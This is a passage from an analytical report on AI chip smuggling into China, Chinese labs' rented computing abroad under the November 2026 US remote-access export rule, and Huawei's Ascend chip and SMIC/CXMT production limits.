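The Megaspeed case is weaker because it rests mainly on a difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs uncatalogued, worth about $1.7 billion at the same average price.

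The missing chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere between none and all of the 50,000 reached China.

The Wall Street Journal later alleged that Megaspeed had helped send about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* repeats the allegation but distinguishes it from confirmed facts. The $12 billion is more than twice the value of everything Bloomberg had found Megaspeed importing, so at least one of the two accounts is badly incomplete.

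By early December 2026 the US had announced no charges against Megaspeed. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they now need a licence to receive any item covered by US export rules and will probably not get one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't find that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the other six is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its listing a mistake and denied ever diverting controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

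Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of illegal transfers, as The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports. The ministry has since said that it "has never cleared" the company. The ministry is now checking with customs whether the chips left Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

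Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that they did. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. A full count that outsiders could check would be stronger evidence than anything published so far.

### Estimating the total from diverted chips

In April 2026 Epoch AI used two separate calculations to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad.

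The first calculation starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up the cases reported in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of those H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. Each figure is well above the number of chips in that case because many of the chips were Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

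Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of this step:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents

The 30,000 stands for all the smaller cases. The last step is to account for undiscovered smuggling by dividing the known total by the share that investigators and journalists have detected. If they have found a quarter of the smuggled chips, the true total is four times what they found.

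| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The detection rate alone can therefore change the estimate eightfold. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It based this partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also argued that catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments, so investigators should find a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other illegal goods. That's reasonable, but chip smuggling may not closely resemble tax evasion, and nobody can directly measure what investigators have missed.

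Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Estimating the total from the resale market

The second calculation multiplies the number of people selling smuggled chips inside China, where the trade is legal, by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts.

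Sales per seller are even less certain. Epoch AI generally assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for larger sellers during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up the total to include the rest. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 chips a year, which implies about 146,000 smuggled chips in total.

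This simulation gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations' results, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain firmer numbers than interviews with sellers. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the combined median is closer to the resale figure because both sets of results include a few very high totals, and averaging them raises the median.

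Averaging also narrows the interval, but that is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Some cases appear in both lists, and both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

### How the estimates compare

Erich Grunewald, whose 2026 forecast proved too high for legal H200s, had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024 with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk took their figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI puts the results side by side, in thousands of H100-equivalents with 90% intervals:

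| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree less about the number of chips smuggled in 2025 (280,000 and 216,000, respectively) than about the chips' computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were Blackwells. The similar counts are only weak confirmation of each other, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from the same work. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

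If The Wall Street Journal's allegation about Megaspeed is true, all three estimates are probably too low. At the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumed for Megaspeed, $12 billion would buy about 780,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of all the AI computing power inside China. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the smuggled share at about a fifth, according to Mint. The two estimates are compatible because the institute's total also includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's total would reduce the smuggled share to a little under a quarter.

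### What smuggled chips are good for

xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it could plan its data centres around its chips. Many smuggled chips arrive in small lots. The Wall Street Journal found sellers who handled dozens of chips a month, and one seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Scattered chips of different models are hard to combine for one large training run, as SpaceX found at Colossus 1. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would need more than 12 years to do the computation that 100,000 could do in 90 days.

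Repairs are another problem. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia says it gives diverted servers no support or software updates. For this reason, ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are of much use in large clusters, though it adds that nobody knows how well other engineers can fix them. Small groups of chips are still useful for inference and experiments, which take up most of a lab's computing power.

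Some of the alleged shipments were also much larger than a few hundred chips. One broker described a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips, more than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. At Epoch AI's prices, the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment would have held about 16,000 chips. If only a few customers bought them, each could have built a substantial cluster.

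Chinese labs' training runs have also been small enough for such clusters. At the 35% utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, about 1,600 of Nvidia's B300s could perform V4-Pro's estimated pre-training in 90 days. DeepSeek probably used Blackwells for V4, and a US official claimed, without giving evidence, that they were in Inner Mongolia. If so, their presence there broke US rules, and smuggled chips helped to train one of China's best models. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese lab has a smuggled cluster as large as those that leading American labs use.

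### Enforcement and location tracking

The Justice and Commerce departments said in their November statement that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Singapore has a separate case involving Aperia International, to which Epoch AI's list attributes about 10,000 chips. In November, prosecutors there brought 41 charges over the purchase of 917 servers from Aperia, and the case now covers five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

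Nvidia had long played down the problem. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 1 December he acknowledged to lawmakers under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, cited in The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed hadn't diverted any.

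The day before his testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that checks which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery and limit the types and quantities of chips it exports to particular countries, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

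CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that each data-centre GPU has carried a digital certificate since it was made. The tracking software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to Nvidia. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay helps to locate it without satellite positioning, because a signal takes longer to travel further. Nvidia and American inspectors can then compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

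Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The system should help Nvidia detect future losses sooner, because it would notice when a registered chip stopped reporting, but it won't recover the chips already in China.

Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips, and in November 2026 senators were considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later suggests he was right.

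## Chinese labs' rented computing abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Renting Nvidia's best chips abroad was simpler for Chinese companies than smuggling them in, and until November 2026 nearly everyone in the business treated it as legal. Estimates of how much they rented range from about a quarter to more than a third of China's total computing power.

### Why companies could rent what they couldn't buy

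Export controls traditionally apply to goods. A seller needs a licence to send an H100 to Beijing because the chip crosses a border, but when an engineer in Beijing logs in to an H100 in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS, which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), had advised cloud companies that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It reasoned that a cloud provider doesn't ship anything to its user.

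In October 2023 BIS stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through their foreign affiliates. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" that was based in China or Macau or had its ultimate parent there. This requirement came into doubt in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy an H100 without a licence, but as most people read the rules, it could still rent one from a Singaporean company.

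National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which involved no export. TweakTown's *Loophole* repeats a report by The Information that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips there from Oracle.

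The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would count remote access as an export, so that BIS could require licences for cloud services and punish companies that broke the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May for covering foreign and American data centres together, because Chinese companies shut out of the foreign ones would try the American ones. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when the administration acted on its own in November.

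### ByteDance and its suppliers

ByteDance, for example, trains models on Nvidia servers that a cloud company outside China buys and installs in a country such as Malaysia. ByteDance's engineers send their code and training data to the site and run the job there. They then copy the trained model, which is a file of numbers, back to China, so ByteDance never needs to possess the chips.

ByteDance's largest known project is a cluster with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that ByteDance also got access to Nvidia chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* quotes Nvidia saying that it evaluates and clears all its cloud partners before they receive its products. That check concerns the company buying the chips. As most people understood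 the rules, it mattered little who rented the chips afterwards.

Renting also gave ByteDance better chips than it could buy. The US didn't license Blackwells for China, but it didn't limit how many a Chinese company could rent.

The size of these rentals is hard to estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. The Johor cluster is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

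The figure for Tencent is firmer. The company had a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 in less than three days and of V4-Pro in about eight. Tencent has rented through Datasection, whose Blackwell chips are mainly in Japan and Australia, according to Wccftech.

A lab that rents computing capacity may have to share it with other customers, and it gets new chips on the operator's schedule rather than its own. Tom's Hardware raised these drawbacks when Chinese labs were negotiating to rent systems with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in South-East Asia and the Middle East.

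ChinaTalk goes further and doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a single large site. The chips that must exchange data quickly are all in the same building, so a fraction of a second's delay in an engineer's commands from Beijing makes little difference. Latency would be a serious problem for a lab that tried to combine chips in several countries. ByteDance and Alibaba do train models in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

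### How much China rents

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's computing power comes from remote access and about a fifth from smuggled chips. The remote access figure comes from an article in The Economist, republished by Hindustan Times, which doesn't explain how the institute calculated it.

ChinaTalk, which has published its method, gives a higher estimate, with a median of 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is about 36% of its total for China, 2.8 million. ChinaTalk gave each known project by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia a range of possible sizes. It did the same for American, European and other Asian data centres, using tender documents and press reports, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges.

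A second author at ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power it would take to train and serve China's models. The two didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but he concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His method also can't separate rented chips from smuggled or domestic ones.

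*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published by the researcher Cassia King on 22 May 2026, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The two ends measure different things. For the upper end, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then what the American frontier labs use, which leaves about 11 million. After a closer look at the smaller buyers, she concludes that about 9 million are available for anyone to rent. China would have to be renting all of them to reach the upper end.

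King based the lower figure on rentals that journalists have reported, and she thinks it is probably close to the truth if their reports are accurate. It could easily be too low, because it leaves out any deals that reporters missed.

The estimates are closer than they look. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents physically inside China. If rented chips made up a quarter of China's total, it would be renting about 600,000, close to King's lower figure and at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. So 600,000 to 1 million seems a reasonable guess for the period before the rule. The rented chips were probably more useful to Chinese labs than the same amount of computing power inside China, because many were Blackwells in large clusters, while much of the hardware inside China is older, slower or scattered.

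### The rule and its threshold

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the text of its November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

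The main change in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

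The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. BIS doesn't translate this into hardware, but the National Law Review does. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. It takes 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would exceed the threshold about 45 times over. The AI Diffusion Rule, which never came into force, would have let each customer have more than twice as much every year without a licence.

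At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3.0×10¹⁷ FLOP per second. For the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3, that gives

3.3×10²⁴ ÷ 3.0×10¹⁷ ≈ 11 million seconds, or about 127 days

The table extends the sum to other training runs mentioned in earlier sections.

| Training run | Compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP | About 1 year |
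| GPT-4o (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP | 1 to 5 years |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3×10²⁶ FLOP | About 32 years |

A Chinese lab could therefore still rent enough computing power, without anyone needing a licence, to train a model like V3, which was impressive in December 2024, but not enough to train a current flagship in a useful time. A lab might get even less than this, because BIS appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Five labs sharing one site would have about 150 H100s each.

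### Linked sites, middlemen and existing customers

An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share work and data over a network, even when the connection is only digital. Small rentals at unconnected sites seem to fall outside the count. A lab could use them for experiments and serving users, but not for one big training run, which would require linking the sites.

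The control covers "indirect" access, so it still applies when a Japanese company rents chips and passes the access on to a Chinese lab. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also includes cases in which a non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it.

All of this depends on what the seller knows. A company that sells servers must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

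The control also covers chips already installed. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large number to ByteDance, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to any operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

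The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, posts or videos, if they are reported to BIS. ByteDance's apps depend on these systems. The exemption applies only if the Chinese customer uses the chips for nothing else. A cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a language model at night wouldn't qualify, nor would one that generates videos.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

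The rule will affect ByteDance's suppliers differently. Oracle is American, so it can still bring chips into Johor without the new country licence. But if the chips are for ByteDance and exceed the threshold, section 744.24 applies to Oracle too. For those chips, a regional company such as Aolani would need a licence under both the country requirement and section 744.24.

### The dispute over the old rule

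BIS also claims that many of the earlier rentals were already illegal. It reads the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule as covering chips sent to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of the centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

This surprised the industry, because BIS had earlier issued guidance that computing services were outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The claims don't strictly contradict the guidance, which was about the service a cloud company provides, while the 2023 rule was about shipping the chip. A seller who knew that a new cluster in Malaysia was mainly for ByteDance could arguably have needed a licence for the shipment,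 even if renting out the finished cluster was free of controls. But if BIS believed this in 2023, it didn't explain it for three years, while companies were openly building such clusters.

The new rule has a weaker legal basis where it applies to operators who ship nothing. BIS covers them by classifying a change in how they use their chips as a "transfer". WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. A company that challenges the rule in court will probably cite that support. Until a court accepts such a challenge, operators have to decide whether Chinese customers are worth the risk of losing their chip supply.

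The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese lab can still rent there unless Congress passes the bill. The Carnegie Endowment warned of this in May.

### Effects by early December

Two weeks after the rule took effect, its visible effects were mostly announcements. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and that updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. He also said Alibaba was training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

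These statements are worth taking seriously because executives don't like telling investors that their products will be late. But they are forecasts, and engineers at Alibaba and elsewhere complained about a lack of computing power well before November. The Straits Times reports that the restrictions have "largely cut off" Chinese labs from newer chips. That description is premature for chips the labs were already renting, since the operators have until February to get licences, and BIS may grant some.

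Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the mood among developers as worried but "not yet depressed". His post calling this the "darkest hour" for China's AI models circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, saw little effect on firms that build applications, because few of them train their own models.

How much computing power China would lose depends on BIS's licensing decisions. If BIS refused every licence and all the rented capacity disappeared, China would lose about a quarter of its total by the Institute for Progress's figures, or 36% by ChinaTalk's. The actual loss should be smaller, because recommender systems and small rentals can continue.

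The Economist expects smaller labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai to suffer most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, will get first access to good Chinese ones, and have income from other businesses. The small labs lose money and need new models to attract funding. "Without cash-generating businesses to fall back on, stalling out is an existential risk," Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told the magazine. An investor in Shanghai said engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they couldn't get chips.

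### Workarounds and China's response

Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, says middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Section 744.24 would still cover large clusters leased this way, because it applies worldwide and includes indirect access. The arrangement would therefore work only as long as sellers and American officials didn't find out who was using the chips. A large cluster's users are easier to hide than the cluster itself, which is presumably why BIS put so much of the burden on sellers.

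The Chinese government could avoid relying on middlemen by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, which is uncertain, they would roughly replace all the computing power China was renting abroad, by the lower estimates. They would also be inside China, so a change in American rental rules wouldn't affect them. As of early December, the government had announced no plan to admit them.

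So far, companies have responded mainly by turning to Chinese hardware. They had already begun using it to run finished models, but most still preferred Nvidia for training. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects the pressure to speed up the move and thinks it will become "irreversible" once Chinese chips and software work well together. Nvidia has long warned that export controls would push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. The rental rule is a stronger test of that warning than the earlier controls, because under those controls Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia's chips abroad and kept writing software for them.

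## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits on Chinese production

If Chinese labs lose the Nvidia chips they rent abroad, most of the replacements will have to come from Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's most powerful AI chips. Huawei can't make enough of them. "We do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China," Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

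### The current chips and the roadmap to 2029

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, which went into production in early 2026, has cheaper and slower memory. It suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, because the chip can work on all the words at once and so does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. It is meant for training and for the second stage of inference, when the model generates its answer one token at a time.

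The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, using figures from Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI and the two companies. Speeds are in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations per second, and the figures for future chips are planned values.

| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | – | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 |
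| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 19–22 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

The 950 has half the 8-bit speed of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, which labs increasingly use for inference. Huawei has brought the 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That would halve the gap with Rubin if Huawei can make the chip in quantity. But even the 980, due three years after Rubin's release, would be slower than Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind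 until at least 2030.

Huawei's plans for memory bandwidth are more competitive. The Ascend 980 would have much higher bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin, but it would need memory that no Chinese company can make today.

### Linking weaker chips into one system

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, the model before the 950, across 16 racks. Nvidia's equivalent is a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. On 16-bit numbers, their peak speeds are

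384 × 0.752 ≈ 289 quadrillion FLOP per second for Huawei

72 × 2.25 ≈ 162 quadrillion FLOP per second for Nvidia

The Huawei system is therefore about 1.8 times as fast on paper but uses about four times as much electricity, according to tportal's *Kina pokušava sustići SAD u presudnoj utrci, no ključ drži*, which draws on The Economist. That is more than twice as much electricity per operation.

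Copper cables only work over short distances and can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei has to use optical links, which fail more often. Eric Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to another path almost instantly when one fails (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). There don't seem to be any independent tests of this. A bigger system also has more parts that can break, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-GPU rack.

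The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack, which has 72 GPUs. Huawei needs about 114 times as many chips to reach that level.

At this size, Huawei can no longer let every chip communicate with every other at full speed. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data going from one pod to another passes through shared switches, where it may have to wait. Software can reduce the delays by keeping the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's may suit the design, because each chip needs to store and run only a few experts. But Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well distant chips communicate.

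Huawei has installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei links chips together to make up for their individual weakness, and this clearly works well enough for customers to buy the systems. But it also uses up scarce chips faster, which makes Huawei's production problem worse.

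### Lithography and SMIC's factories

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with patterned light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. TSMC's most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export restrictions keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines that shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water. Kwang and Lee describe this method in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

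SMIC can print finer lines than these machines normally allow by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure slows production and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

China has reportedly begun to mass-produce its own 193-nanometre lithography machines, which would help SMIC expand if foreign suppliers cut it off but wouldn't replace EUV machines. China's reported EUV prototypes are most likely far from being reliable tools, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

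Many of SMIC's chips are also unusable. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited yields (the share of chips that work) of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC for comparable processes. Yield falls quickly as the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, gets larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI estimates that if 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, only about 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would.

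This probably explains why the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei cut them to about 400 in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, that would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. SMIC's yield mattered less for the 910C because TSMC made many of its dies. McGuire suspected this explanation in December 2025, when he noticed that Huawei's own roadmap showed a drop in performance.

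Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected it to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Morgan Stanley put all of China at about 8,000 wafers a month that year for processes of 12 nanometres and below, rising to 42,000 in 2028, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*.

Even the low figure looks sufficient for Huawei's plans in 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a 35% yield about 49 work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. With two dies in each, that requires roughly 3,600 wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, and packaging ruins some good dies, so SMIC has little spare capacity. But it should be able to make more processors than Huawei can get HBM for.

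### High-bandwidth memory

China's main hope for HBM is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. CXMT is good at making DRAM chips. But it struggles to stack them and connect them with about 3,000 tiny vertical wires, according to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which relays a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun.

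One faulty layer can ruin a stack, so if each layer of an eight-layer stack had an 85% chance of being sound, only about 27% of stacks would work. CXMT reportedly achieves a similar yield, 25 to 30%, with HBM3. About 70% of the working stacks then pass the final test, which leaves 18 to 21% of all stacks usable.

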